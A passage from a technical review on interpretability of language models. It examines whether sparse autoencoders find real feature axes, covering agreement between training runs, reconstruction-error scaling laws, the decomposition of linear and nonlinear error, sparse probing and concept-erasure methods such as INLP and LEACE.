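The context-binding latents would be consistent with a symmetric subspace. In one passage, one latent of a pair was active on facts about casinos, and its opposite was active on the search for a buyer. In another passage, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. Steering along the atoms moved the text towards the topic that the latent had marked in that passage. A language model compared the results with examples from the same passage and found 2 to 5 percent of them unclear for the most successful pairs. When it compared them with examples from other passages, it found 53 to 80 percent unclear.

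Sun and colleagues suggest that these directions could work like registers, which store whichever topic is current. But any axis through a round cloud of topics would behave similarly, because two topics in a passage would usually fall on different sides of it, and the topics would change from passage to passage. Steering along random directions in the dense subspace could distinguish the two explanations. The SAE's atoms would be arbitrary if random directions worked as well, whereas much worse results would mean that the model uses the atoms' particular directions.

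Sun and colleagues acknowledge that dense latents may together span the same subspace as the true dense directions without individually matching them. Because dense directions are often active together, many combinations of them reconstruct the activations equally well. Sun and colleagues could assign a function to fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are noisy sums of sparse features.

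The size of the dense subspace limits how much this could matter. At layer 25, the 21 dense alphabet latents made up a fifth of all dense latents, so there were about 105 in total. These span at most about 105 of the model's 2,304 dimensions, and probably fewer because many come in opposite pairs. Training several SAEs and checking whether the dense latents recur would be a sensitive test, because with so few latents, chance matches between runs would be very rare.

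Results from other models are mixed. In Delisle and Tan's SAEs, any atom closely aligned with the first principal component recurred in every run. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequently active latents tended to be shared by all nine of their SAEs for Pythia 160M, but they also found many unmatched latents that were active more often than the average shared one.

The evidence so far suggests that some dense latents follow axes that the network uses, while others may be arbitrary axes of a subspace with up to a few dozen dimensions. A subspace of that size would be far too small to account for most of what SAEs miss.

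### Training dictionaries to agree

Besides making results reproducible, training methods designed for consistency can help identify why different SAE runs disagree. Better training should make the runs converge if they disagree because of how SAEs learn, but not if they disagree because the activations have no preferred axes.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, trace much of the inconsistency to the encoder. A standard encoder computes all latents in a single pass and often gets them wrong even with good atoms, and training then adjusts the atoms to these faulty codes. Their method, ConSDL, has no encoder. It repeats three steps:

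1. With the dictionary fixed, it searches for the best sparse code of each activation under an $\ell_1$ penalty.
2. It keeps the active latents and recalculates their strengths without the penalty, which would otherwise make them too small.
3. It updates the atoms to reduce the reconstruction error, with an extra penalty on atoms that are active together and point in similar directions.

The first test used artificial activations in 768 dimensions, each made from about 60 known features. With 3,072 equally common features, an SAE that keeps only the largest latents recovered atoms with an average cosine of 0.98 to the true ones. With 12,288 features, the average fell to 0.18, not far above the 0.14 typical for the closest of 12,288 random directions. ConSDL recovered the features almost perfectly in both cases, and also when some features were far more common than others. As in the experiment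 by Korznikov and colleagues, standard SAEs failed on activations that do have a sparse basis, so an SAE's failure is poor evidence that activations lack one.

On activations from two language models and two vision models, the atoms ConSDL found in different runs had an average matched cosine of 0.84, and their latents had an average correlation of 0.78. These figures are 17.6 and 35.9 percent higher than the averages for six SAE designs, although the best SAE design came within 2 percent of ConSDL for atoms. ConSDL reconstructed the activations about as accurately as the other methods, so its greater consistency did not come from leaving much more out.

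The remaining disagreement sets a rough limit on how many atoms could be arbitrary. Suppose some atoms cover a round cloud of about 100 dimensions, where the best match between runs has a cosine of about 0.4, and all the others match perfectly. An average of 0.84 would then mean that about a quarter of the atoms cover the cloud. The true share is probably lower, since some ordinary features will also match imperfectly. This limit applies only to the number of atoms, because a method with an $\ell_1$ penalty may use few atoms on a round cloud and leave most of the cloud's variance in the error.

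Choi and colleagues suggest several reasons why agreement was lower on real activations than on artificial ones. Real activations may contain more features, features whose frequencies differ more, or structure that is not a sparse sum of directions. They do not try to decide between these explanations, and they tested only small models.

Agreement between SAEs is informative only if the training method does not itself produce it. Paulo and Belrose note that other researchers had some success matching latents between SAEs for neighbouring layers in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. But DeepMind had started all of those SAEs from the same random seed, which probably contributed to the result. Two SAEs with the same starting weights could agree on axes even for a round cloud of activations, which has no preferred axes.

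Methods that treat all rotations alike do not have this problem. *Aligned Training* (2026), for example, requires the inner product of each latent's encoder vector and atom to equal 1. This condition survives any rotation, so it cannot favour particular axes of a round cloud. It still made SAEs for Gemma 2 2B more consistent, which suggests that part of their earlier disagreement came from the freedom of the encoder. (The optimiser Adam does not treat all rotations alike, so even here a slight preference for some axes is possible.)

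Combining several runs is another way to get a consistent dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the atoms of many SAEs, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often, and briefly trained a new SAE starting from them. It explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE, so most of what an SAE reconstructs does not require unstable atoms. But during this training, some atoms drifted towards directions that reappear less often, perhaps because those directions were slightly better for reconstruction. We would expect this drift if a small part of the activation had no preferred axes, but also if the SAE were picking up rare features.

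Even if every training run produced the same atoms, they might not be the network's true features. Nelson and colleagues define a good SAE by whether repeated training yields the same atoms and codes, but they treat this consistency as only a precondition for finding the true features. In their account, an SAE may approximate a curved surface with flat patches. With enough data, a good enough fit and sufficiently distinct atoms, every run could find the same patches, even though the network uses the surface as a whole. Consistent atoms are therefore evidence against the activations forming a round cloud, but not against their lying on a curved surface.

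To make the comparison more precise, researchers could run a control experiment in which they add an artificial Gaussian block of known size to real activations, in directions where the activations vary little. They could then measure how much the agreement between runs falls and how much of the block ends up in the reconstruction error. This would show how large a naturally occurring Gaussian block would have to be for a given method to detect it.

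## What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

A code without preferred axes may show up in an SAE's reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$, as well as in disagreement between training runs over the atoms learned. Leaving out this error makes the network's predictions worse. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations. When they ran GPT-4 on the SAE's reconstructions, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

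### The constant in the scaling law

Gao and colleagues also measured how the error falls as SAEs grow. A pure power law in the number of latents $N$ described their results less well than a power law plus a constant:

$$\text{FVU}(N, K) = A(K)\,N^{-\alpha(K)} + C(K)$$

Here $K$ is the number of active latents. With the fitted values, the constant $C$ is about 0.20 for $K = 32$ and 0.18 for $K = 128$, so quadrupling the number of active latents lowers it only slightly. For 16 million latents with 32 active, the formula gives a total of 0.30, and two thirds of that would remain no matter how large the dictionary became.

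The constant surprised Gao and colleagues, because a large enough dictionary can have an atom next to every possible activation. They suggested that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, the least structured being Gaussian noise, and that an SAE improves more slowly on the less structured ones. On artificial Gaussian data in 768 dimensions, with 32 active latents, the error fell roughly as $N^{-0.04}$, where $N$ is the total number of latents. On activations from GPT-2 Small, it fell roughly as $N^{-0.26}$. Using ten times as many latents therefore cut the error by 9 percent on the Gaussian data and 45 percent on the real activations.

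The formula for ideal dictionaries gives an exponent of $2K/m$, or 0.083 for this Gaussian data, so the trained SAEs improved about half as fast as the best possible ones. The formula also implies that the exponent is proportional to the number of active latents available for the cloud. If an SAE used only 4 of its 32 active latents on a Gaussian cloud of this size, the exponent would drop to about 0.005, and a dictionary a thousand times larger would remove only about 3 percent of the cloud's error. No experiment could distinguish this from a constant. A round cloud can therefore explain the constant, but so can anything else that SAEs are slow to improve on, such as features that hardly occur in the training data.

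Gao and colleagues fitted their law at one layer of GPT-4. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, extended the analysis to all 844 residual-stream SAEs in Gemma Scope, which cover the 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Most layers have SAEs of only two sizes, too few to fit a constant, so Zaher and colleagues could estimate one at only six layers. The rate of improvement with size varied widely between layers and was lowest in the middle and at the end of the network. The rate five sixths of the way through, where Gao and colleagues had worked, was within about 0.03 of their value for GPT-4. Wider SAEs in this collection had different training budgets, so part of the measured trend may reflect training rather than size.

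Zaher and colleagues attribute the differences between layers to the shape of the activations. If the activations lie on a curved surface, a few atoms can only match a flat patch, and the surface bends away from it. Across the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, a measure of curvature explained 93 percent of the variation in the rate of improvement, while the number of local dimensions alone explained 81 percent. Because the two measures rise and fall together in real layers, Zaher and colleagues also trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces where they could vary each measure separately. There, the number of dimensions mainly determined the rate of improvement, explaining 82 percent of the variation on its own. Curvature was the better predictor of the error that remained at the largest SAE size, explaining 51 percent of the variation compared with 23 percent for dimension.

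This makes curvature a serious rival explanation of the constant, but the experiment did not fairly test it against a round cloud. The SAEs reconstructed the flat surfaces almost perfectly because those surfaces had at most 16 dimensions and the SAEs had 32 active latents. Two opposite atoms per dimension, in any orientation, would have been enough. The experiment did not include a flat cloud of several hundred dimensions, which would have left a large error without any curvature.

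### Two parts of the error

The scaling curves show only the size of the error. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examined the error vectors themselves, using published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and about 247,000 activations from ordinary text. It left out the first 200 tokens of each passage, which are easier to reconstruct.

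Their main tool is a linear regression from the activation to the error. It finds the matrix $B$ for which $Bx$ is, on average, closest to $e$. They call $Bx$ the linear error and the remainder, $e - Bx$, the nonlinear error. The nonlinear FVU is the share of the activation's variance that neither the SAE nor the regression explains:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} - Bx\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x\rVert^2} = \text{FVU}\,(1 - R^2)$$

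Here $x$ is measured from its mean, and $R^2$ is the share of the error's variance that the regression explains. If an SAE misses 30 percent of the total variance and $R^2$ is 0.5, the linear and nonlinear errors each account for 15 percent of the total variance.

Some of the error is bound to be linearly predictable from the input $x$. Suppose the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is scaled so that stretching or shrinking it would not reduce the error $e$. Then $\mathbb{E}[e \cdot \hat{x}] = 0$, so $\mathbb{E}[e \cdot x] = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert e\rVert^2$. The best prediction of $e$ by a multiple of $x$ is then $\text{FVU} \cdot x$, which explains a share of the error equal to the FVU. If an SAE misses 30 percent of the variance, a linear prediction of its error from $x$ can therefore reach an $R^2$ of at least 0.3, regardless of the code the SAE learns.

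The regressions of Engels and colleagues do more than rescale the activation $x$. The cosine between $Bx$ and $x$ was about 0.5, but it would be 1 if $Bx$ were only a multiple of $x$. They checked this to rule out that $B$ merely corrects for shrinkage, since the Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10 percent too short. Some directions of the activation are therefore much more prominent in the error than others.

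### What a distributed code predicts

If an SAE has no atoms in some subspace, its error contains the activation's entire component in that subspace. Projection onto a subspace is linear, so the regression recovers this component exactly. A round cloud that the SAE omits is therefore part of the linear error, which is why Engels and colleagues suggest that the SAEs may be missing large linear subspaces.

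The prediction changes if the SAE covers part of the cloud with arbitrary atoms. Let $f$ be the share of the cloud's variance that it misses. When the atoms are spread evenly, no direction within the cloud is special, so the best $B$ there is a multiple of the identity, and the calculation above gives $f x$. The linear error is then $f^2$ of the cloud's variance and the nonlinear error is $f(1-f)$:

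| Share missed $f$ | Linear error $f^2$ | Nonlinear error $f(1-f)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

As the share of activation variance that the SAE leaves unexplained falls from 70 to 30 percent, the linear error shrinks to less than a fifth of its earlier size, while the nonlinear error hardly changes. Once the SAE explains 90 percent of the variance, nine tenths of the remaining error is nonlinear.

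Unlearned sparse features behave in much the same way. If their directions are perpendicular to all the features the SAE has learned, they add only linear error. If they are in superposition with the learned features, in random directions across the same dimensions, the regression cannot fully separate the two groups. Then, if the unlearned features hold a share $g$ of the variance, the linear error is $g^2$ and the nonlinear error is $g(1-g)$, as for the cloud.

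An experiment that Engels and colleagues describe as a failure fits this calculation. They built artificial activations in 4,000 dimensions from 100,000 random directions, with about 100 active at a time, and treated a growing fraction of the directions as unlearned. The nonlinear error rose and then fell in a parabola that peaked in the middle, as $g(1-g)$ does, although they had expected it to stay constant.

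A second prediction concerns the size of the error on each token. Suppose $x$ is a sum of perpendicular features, each either absent or present at its own fixed strength $s_i$. Then $\lVert x\rVert^2$ is the sum of $s_i^2$ over the features present, which equals the inner product of $x$ with $\sum_i s_i v_i$, where $v_i$ is the unit direction of feature $i$. So a linear function of the activation predicts the squared norm perfectly. If $x$ instead comes from a round cloud centred on zero, $x$ and $-x$ are equally likely and have the same norm, so no linear function predicts the squared norm at all.

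This test can miss a large cloud because the cloud's norm barely varies. The squared norm of a cloud with $m$ dimensions has a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{2/m}$ times its mean, or 7 percent for 400 dimensions. Suppose such a cloud makes up 80 percent of an error's average squared norm, and sparse features make up the other 20 percent, with their contribution having a standard deviation as large as its mean. The features would then account for 93 percent of the variance in the squared norm between tokens, so the squared norm could be 93 percent predictable even though most of the error was a cloud.

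### What the regressions found

Engels and colleagues report that a linear function of the activation explained 70 to 95 percent of the variation in the squared error norm, and less in the first and last few layers. In most layers, the token's identity, the number of active latents, the norm of the activation and the model's loss were much poorer predictors. Multiplying a small SAE's error norm by a constant also gave a good estimate of a larger SAE's error norm on the same token. Engels and colleagues read the predictable norms as a sign that the errors consist mostly of sparse features that the SAEs have not learned. The results do show that sparse or at least asymmetric structure drives the variation between tokens, but as the calculation shows, this variation may come from a small part of the error.

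For the error vectors, $R^2$ ranged from 15 to 72 percent and fell as SAEs became wider or used more active latents. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the nonlinear FVU was roughly constant across SAEs of very different widths with the same number of active latents (L0). At the other layers examined closely, it seemed to fall somewhat with width, although few SAEs were available there. The nonlinear FVU also fell as the number of active latents increased.

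To interpret this pattern, Engels and colleagues model the activation as a sum of sparse features plus a dense component $D(x)$, which could be Gaussian noise, nonlinear features or anything else without a low-dimensional linear description. If the SAE has learned the $m$ most common of $n$ features, with slightly wrong directions $\hat{v}_i$ and strengths $\hat{a}_i$, the error is

$$e = D(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(a_i v_i - \hat{a}_i \hat{v}_i\right) + \sum_{i=m+1}^{n} a_i v_i$$

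The first sum is what they call introduced error, the mistakes the SAE makes on features it has learned. The second contains the features it has not learned. They propose that the linear error consists mostly of the dense component and unlearned features, and the nonlinear error mostly of introduced error. If so, a larger dictionary would reduce only the linear error, because it would leave fewer features unlearned. They also fitted a power law plus a constant to the total error in layer 20. The constant was higher than the nonlinear FVU, so some linear error would remain even in an enormous SAE. In their model, that remainder is the dense component, which makes it the natural place to look for a distributed code.

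In a test on activations of known composition, made from an SAE's own reconstructions plus noise, the estimated dense component had a correlation of 0.98 with the noise added to the input, and the estimated introduced error had a correlation of 0.90 with the noise added to the output. The regression can therefore separate the dense component from introduced error when the features resemble an SAE's atoms. But the model assumes that a sparse code cannot learn any of the dense component, whereas an overcomplete dictionary can cover part of a cloud. In the SAE for layer 20 with 16,000 latents, the linear and nonlinear errors were about equally large. If they came mainly from one cloud or one set of overlapping features, the missed share would be near 0.5, where $f(1-f)$ changes least. We would therefore expect a flat nonlinear error from a partly covered cloud or from unlearned features in superposition,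 as well as from introduced error.

The shrinking linear error is better evidence for unlearned features, but only if it shrinks fast enough. With the Gaussian exponent of 0.04, an SAE that misses half of a cloud would still miss 42 percent after growing by a factor of 64, and the linear error would fall by 28 percent. Unlearned features could account for a much steeper fall. Engels and colleagues also cite direct evidence that larger SAEs learn new features. Earlier researchers found some that were entirely absent from smaller SAEs, and showed that the frequency of a concept, such as a chemical element or a city, predicts whether an SAE has learned it. Unlearned features are therefore certainly part of the linear error, but they may not be all of it.

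### Learning from the error

If the linear error consisted of ordinary missing features, a second SAE should be able to find them. Engels and colleagues trained one new SAE on the linear error of the layer 20 SAE and another on its nonlinear error. The SAE trained on linear error left 54 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 59 percent for the one trained on nonlinear error. Explanations written by a language model also predicted the activity of the linear-error SAE's latents about 5 percentage points better.

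The paper concludes that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features. Both differences support this, but they are small. More strikingly, both SAEs missed over half of the variance, and even the 46 percent that the first SAE explained doesn't require any sparse features. An ideal code with 16,384 atoms, 60 of them active, would explain as much of the variance in a round cloud of about 1,900 dimensions, which has no sparse features. The atoms learned from the linear error have slightly better explanations, which favours some sparse structure there, but arbitrary atoms can also have plausible explanations.

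The two parts differed more clearly in how predictable their norms were. A linear function of the activation predicted the squared norm of the linear error considerably better than that of the nonlinear error, which is consistent with the linear part containing more sparse features. A linear function also predicted the squared norm of the whole activation almost perfectly. Engels and colleagues take this as support for linear representation, but a single dominant direction could produce the same result.

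The network uses at least some of both the linear and the nonlinear parts of the SAE's error. In layer 20, Engels and colleagues replaced the activation with the reconstruction plus one part of the error, and measured how much of the SAE's damage to next-token prediction this repaired. Each part repaired the damage roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps a slight advantage for the linear error. If one part had been unused noise, adding it back should have made no difference. The experiment can't distinguish a distributed code from missing features, because a network could use either.

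### Encoder error and dictionary error

An SAE can fail to reconstruct an activation because it lacks suitable atoms (dictionary error) or because its encoder selects the wrong ones (encoder error). One can measure encoder error by keeping the atoms fixed and replacing the encoder with a better search.

Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder in layer 20 with gradient pursuit, which adds atoms one at a time and adjusts the strengths of those already chosen. For each activation, it used the same number of atoms as the original encoder. The total FVU fell by only 3 to 5 percent, and the nonlinear FVU barely changed. Gao and colleagues had tried a more limited version, in which the encoder still chose the latents and only their strengths changed. This noticeably improved the reconstruction for SAEs with an $\ell_1$ penalty and for those that keep the $K$ largest latents.

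The small gain from gradient pursuit suggests that most of the error comes from the dictionary. But a greedy search can miss the best combination of atoms, so the encoder error may be somewhat larger than this gain indicates. The test also keeps the trained atoms fixed. Choi and colleagues argued that a poor encoder makes the atoms worse during training. If so, replacing the encoder afterwards would not repair the dictionary. Dictionary error could therefore mean either that the code has no good atoms or that training failed to find them.

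Other SAEs in the same model provide some evidence that the layer 20 SAE misses sparse structure. The activation in layer 20 is the sum of the previous layer's activation, the output of an attention layer and the output of an MLP, and Gemma Scope includes SAEs for all three. A linear map from the reconstructions of any one of them predicted 6 to 10 percent of the total error in layer 20 and 4 to 14 percent of the nonlinear error. At least this small part of the error is related to information that another SAE captured with sparse latents, so it may have a sparse description in layer 20 as well.

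### Interactions between features

The nonlinear error could also come from features that do not combine by simple addition. *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) proposes that activations encode both which features are present and how they combine. For example, "surprise" suggests joy when combined with "birthday" but anxiety when combined with "diagnosis". *PolySAE* (2026) similarly argues that "coffee" and "star" together may need a "Starbucks" direction that differs from the sum of their two atoms. *PolySAE* therefore adds products of latents to the decoder but keeps the encoder linear.

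Claflin trained an SAE with 50,000 latents on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA 3B, then trained a second model to predict its error from its latents. The second model contains a linear term and a term for pairs of latents:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\Big(\sum_i u_i z_i\Big)^2 - \sum_i (u_i z_i)^2\right] = \sum_{i<j} u_i u_j\, z_i z_j$$

Each $u_i$ is a learned vector with 300 entries, and the squares and products apply entry by entry. A pair contributes only when both of its latents are active.

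The correction reduced the reconstruction error by 23 percent, but the linear term supplied 95.5 percent of the correction's magnitude and the pairs only 4.5 percent. The linear term does not represent interactions, because adding $Uz$ to the output of a decoder $W_{\text{dec}}\,z$ gives $(W_{\text{dec}} + U)\,z$, which is another ordinary decoder. The SAE also had unusual room for improvement, because Claflin had cut it down to its 250 most active latents for this comparison. That raised its error from 0.136 to 0.37, and the correction lowered it to 0.28.

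In a second experiment, Claflin trained the SAE and both correction terms together. The joint model had an error of 0.162, compared with 0.275 for an SAE alone, which Claflin reports as a 41 percent improvement. Yet the SAE from the first experiment, without any correction terms, had a lower error than the joint model. The effect on the model's predictions came almost entirely from the linear term, which alone reduced the divergence from the original predictions by 50.9 percent. Adding the pairs raised the reduction to 51.9 percent.

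Claflin's evidence that interactions influence behaviour comes from one unit of a further SAE, trained on the pair term. Claflin chose this unit from 7,500 because it responded most strongly to differences between formal and informal, emotional and neutral text. Changing its value had a non-additive effect on the model's preference for words in these categories ($p = 0.027$). This p-value would be weak evidence even if the unit had been chosen in advance. A second unit showed no such effect, and two units from one layer of one small model are too few to establish a general form of coding.

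Claflin also argues that interactions explain why SAE errors disturb a model's predictions more than random errors of the same size. But Engels and colleagues cite later work that compared SAE errors with the difference between two real activations, which is a more realistic disturbance than a random vector. The excess disappeared in that comparison, so interactions aren't needed to explain it.

Interactions could still make up part of the nonlinear error, since a product of two latents is not a linear function of the activation. A model with 300 entries per latent may miss many of these interactions. But they would not support the strong claim. If "coffee" and "star" together add a new direction, that direction is active only when both are present, so it is sparser than either. A larger dictionary could include it as one more atom. The obstacle for an SAE would be the number of pairs, as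 it is with bound pairs of colours and shapes.

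## Testing with probes: how many dimensions carry the property

Reconstruction error and agreement between runs measure a whole dictionary. To study one property, such as whether a text is in French, a researcher can use labelled examples to count how many neurons or SAE latents a probe needs to recover that property. If a handful work as well as the whole activation, the property has a sparse description. If accuracy rises only slowly as the probe gets more latents, the property may have no sparse description, but several ordinary causes produce the same slow rise.

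### Probes with a limited number of inputs

A $k$-sparse probe is a linear classifier with at most $k$ nonzero weights. Researchers plot its accuracy against $k$ and compare it with the accuracy of a probe trained on the whole activation. Finding the best $k$ coordinates is hard, since 1,000 neurons allow about eight trillion sets of five. A common shortcut is to rank the coordinates by how much their averages differ between the two classes and train the probe on the top $k$.

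Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, used such probes to look for more than 100 properties in seven Pythia language models, with $k$ from 256 down to 1. They probed the neurons inside the MLPs, which have a privileged basis, and saw no reason to expect a few coordinates to be enough in the residual stream.

Some properties needed only one neuron. In the middle layers, one neuron responded almost exclusively to French text and another to code in the programming language Go. Compound words in the early layers needed several neurons. Several neurons responded to "social security", for example, but each also responded to many unrelated phrases. The sum of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else, as we would expect from superposition. Larger models needed fewer neurons per property on average, but the number hardly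 changed for parts of speech. For some of the simplest properties, the smallest models needed the fewest neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a larger model may split a broad property, such as text in capitals, into narrower ones for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting.

A probe can need several neurons to detect a property even when the property is not in superposition. If a model has a separate neuron for each sport, a probe for "athlete" has to add up several of them, even though each has a clear meaning. A probe for living female soccer players might need three neurons, one each for "living", "female" and "soccer". The value of $k$ therefore depends partly on whether the researcher's category matches one of the model's.

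### Few latents against the whole activation

SAE latents should suit sparse probes better than neurons do, because SAEs are meant to give each feature its own latent. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, from spotting the phrase "living room" to guessing whether a headline made the front page. They took the activation at the last token in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, ranked the latents by the difference between class averages, and usually trained probes on the top 16 or 128. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

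The AUC rose with $k$ on almost every task, usually fairly smoothly. The gap between one latent and the whole activation varied widely. For "living room", the best single latent reached 0.999 and the whole activation 1.000. For spam messages the figures were 0.907 and 0.999, and for headlines from Trump's presidency they were 0.812 and 0.987.

Probes on SAE latents beat the other methods on only 2.2 percent of the tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues also used validation data to pick the best method for each task. When SAE probes were among the options, they picked one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly worse than without SAE probes. Few training examples, unbalanced classes and wrong labels did not change this result, although a sparse and meaningful basis should help most when data are poor.

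Later work suggests that the gap depends a good deal on the dictionary. In *ReSAE* (2026), ordinary SAEs for Gemma 2 9B scored 0.786 with one latent, 0.817 with two and 0.865 with five. SAEs trained after removing some of what a layer merely passes on scored 0.840, 0.859 and 0.901 with the same numbers of latents. One latent from these SAEs did better than two from the ordinary SAEs for the same model.

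*Shaped SAEs* (Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) reports a design that outperformed older SAEs and raw activations on SAEBench, a standard collection of SAE tests, when probes could use only a few features. Its gains on the 113 tasks were marginal. The encoder can also matter. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), probes on SAE codes and on raw activations tied at 92.21 percent accuracy. When a search for the best sparse code replaced the encoder, probes on eight data sets from Gemma 2 2B improved by 1.2 points on average over an ordinary SAE and slightly outperformed raw activations on six of them.

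Linear probes on the whole activation can outperform SAE latents even when a sparse basis exists by construction. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations made from known features. Linear probes on the whole activation detected the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.974, while the best SAE design reached about 0.88. Such a gap in a language model is therefore no evidence that the property lacks a sparse basis.

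High scores with one latent also need careful interpretation. Korznikov and colleagues found that some SAEs with random parts did about as well as fully trained ones when the probe could use only the best latent. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any property.

### Why a slow rise does not mean that there are no axes

Suppose that an activation has 100 coordinates, and that the averages of the two classes differ by 0.3 standard deviations in each. The noise is Gaussian and independent between coordinates. If a probe averages $k$ of them, the gap between the classes stays at 0.3 while the noise shrinks to $1/\sqrt{k}$, so the gap grows to $0.3\sqrt{k}$ standard deviations. With equally common classes and a threshold halfway between them, the accuracy is

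$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.3\sqrt{k}}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. One coordinate gives 56 percent accuracy, ten give 68 percent, and all 100 give 93 percent. The curve rises slowly to the end, and no small group of coordinates comes close to the whole.

Yet a single direction carries the entire property. The class averages differ by $100 \times 0.3/10 = 3$ along $(1, 1, \dots, 1)/10$, while the noise still has a standard deviation of 1, so this direction alone gives 93 percent. The averages are equal along any perpendicular direction. The slow rise shows only that the property is spread over the original axes. A better axis can still exist, and one always does for a yes-or-no property that a linear probe can read.

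A round cloud covered with arbitrary atoms would produce a similar curve. For example, the cloud might have 100 dimensions and 16,384 atoms pointing in random directions, and the property might be the sign of the activation along some chosen direction. The closest atom then has a cosine of about 0.38 with that direction, and the sign of its inner product with the activation matches the property 62 percent of the time. The best weighted sum of the ten closest atoms matches it roughly 78 percent of the time, and the best weighted sum of the fifty closest matches it roughly 90 percent of the time. Accuracy could also rise slowly for a property that combines dozens of narrow features, even if every feature had its own latent.

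A steep curve is more informative than a gradual one. If a probe on one or two latents does as well as a probe on the whole activation, and the data is well chosen, the property has a short description in that dictionary. A researcher can also compute the curve for a random dictionary of the same size. If the trained dictionary does much better at small $k$, its atoms are more closely related to the property than chance would explain. If it does no better, it has failed to capture the property in a few atoms, though another dictionary might succeed.

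### Removing directions one after another

Another way to look for a distributed property is to remove the direction that a probe finds and check whether a new probe can still succeed. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed doing this repeatedly, a method they called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear probe and scale its weight vector $w$ to length one.
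2. Replace every activation $x$ with $x - w\,(w^\top x)$, which sets the component along $w$ to zero.
3. Train a new probe on the result, and repeat until it does no better than guessing.

In the example with 100 coordinates, every coordinate is informative, but an ideal probe points along $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$, so nothing remains after one round. Needing twenty rounds might suggest that the property occupies twenty dimensions, but it would not show how many coordinates are informative.

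One direction is enough for any yes-or-no label. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the average activations of the two classes. If we remove the component along $\delta$, both classes have the same average $\mu$. Now take any linear probe with weights $w$ and threshold term $b$, and a convex loss $\ell$ such as that of logistic regression. By Jensen's inequality, for each class $y$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(w^\top x + b,\; y)\mid y\right] \;\ge\; \ell(w^\top \mu + b,\; y)$$

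The right-hand side is the loss of a probe that gives every activation the same score, $w^\top\mu + b$, so no linear probe can have a lower loss than a constant guess. In this sense, the linear information is gone. Accuracy is not a convex loss, so a probe with a well-chosen threshold may still beat chance, as in the earlier parity example with two coordinates.

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived a formula that makes the class averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible on average. For a yes-or-no label it becomes

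$$x' = x - \delta\;\frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - \bar{x})}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations and $\bar{x}$ their overall mean. The formula reads each activation along $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ and then shifts it along $\delta$. It needs no repeated training, and it changes activations along one direction only, however many neurons that direction involves.

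INLP often takes more rounds because a good probe gives less weight to noisy directions, so it usually points closer to $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ than to $\delta$. Suppose the class averages differ by 1 in each of two coordinates, and the noise has variance 1 in the first and 4 in the second. The best probe has weights proportional to (1, 0.25) and an accuracy of 71 percent. After we remove its direction, the perpendicular direction still gives 57 percent, so INLP takes a second round. Removing $\delta = (1, 1)$ instead would have reduced accuracy to chance in one round.

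Limited data have the same effect. In the example with 100 coordinates, a direction estimated from the class averages of 1,000 examples is typically about 12 degrees off. Removing it leaves a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations between the class means, so an ideal second probe could still reach 62 percent accuracy. The number of rounds also depends on the penalty on the probe's weights. If ten neurons hold nearly noiseless copies of the label, a probe with an $\ell_1$ penalty may rely on one neuron at a time and need ten rounds. A probe with a squared penalty spreads its weight evenly over the copies, so one round removes them all.

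The number of INLP rounds thus depends on how far each trained probe is from the difference between the class averages. It can show that other directions still predict the label after the first probe's direction is removed, which matters to someone who wants to hide the label, but it does not count the property's dimensions or copies.

Counting dimensions is more meaningful for labels with more values. The averages of $c$ classes span at most $c - 1$ dimensions around their overall mean, and the linear information about a label made of $q$ numbers occupies at most $q$ dimensions. To find a property with a hundred degrees of freedom, a researcher needs labels that vary in at least a hundred ways. Even then, the count measures only the size of the subspace, not whether it has preferred axes.

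### Redundant codes and joint codes

A code is redundant if almost any subset of its coordinates is enough to recover the property, and joint if recovery requires all of them. Both are "distributed" in everyday language, but damage to a few coordinates hardly affects a redundant code and destroys a joint one.

A researcher can test for redundancy by training probes on random subsets of coordinates as well as the best ones. The table gives the average accuracy on random subsets of ten coordinates for four artificial codes. In the first three, the noise is independent and Gaussian, and gaps are measured in standard deviations.

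| Code | 1 coordinate | 5 | 9 | All 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated: one coordinate has a gap of 3, the rest none | 54% | 72% | 89% | 93% |
| Spread: every coordinate has a gap of 0.95 | 68% | 86% | 92% | 93% |
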